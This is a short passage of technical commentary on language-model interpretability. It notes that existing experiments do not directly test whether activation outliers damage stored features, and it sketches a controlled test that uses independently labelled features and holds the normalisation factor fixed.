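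None of these experiments directly tests whether outliers damage stored features. They measure the loss, benchmark scores or the quality of an autoencoder, all of which can change for other reasons. A direct test would use features that researchers can label independently, such as the language of a text, and measure how much of each feature's variance the readouts explain with and without the outlier. The test would need to keep the normalisation factor fixed while removing the outlier to isolate the effect of overlap. A second comparison could change only the factor to isolate the effect of shrinking. No such test appears to have been published for a trained language model.
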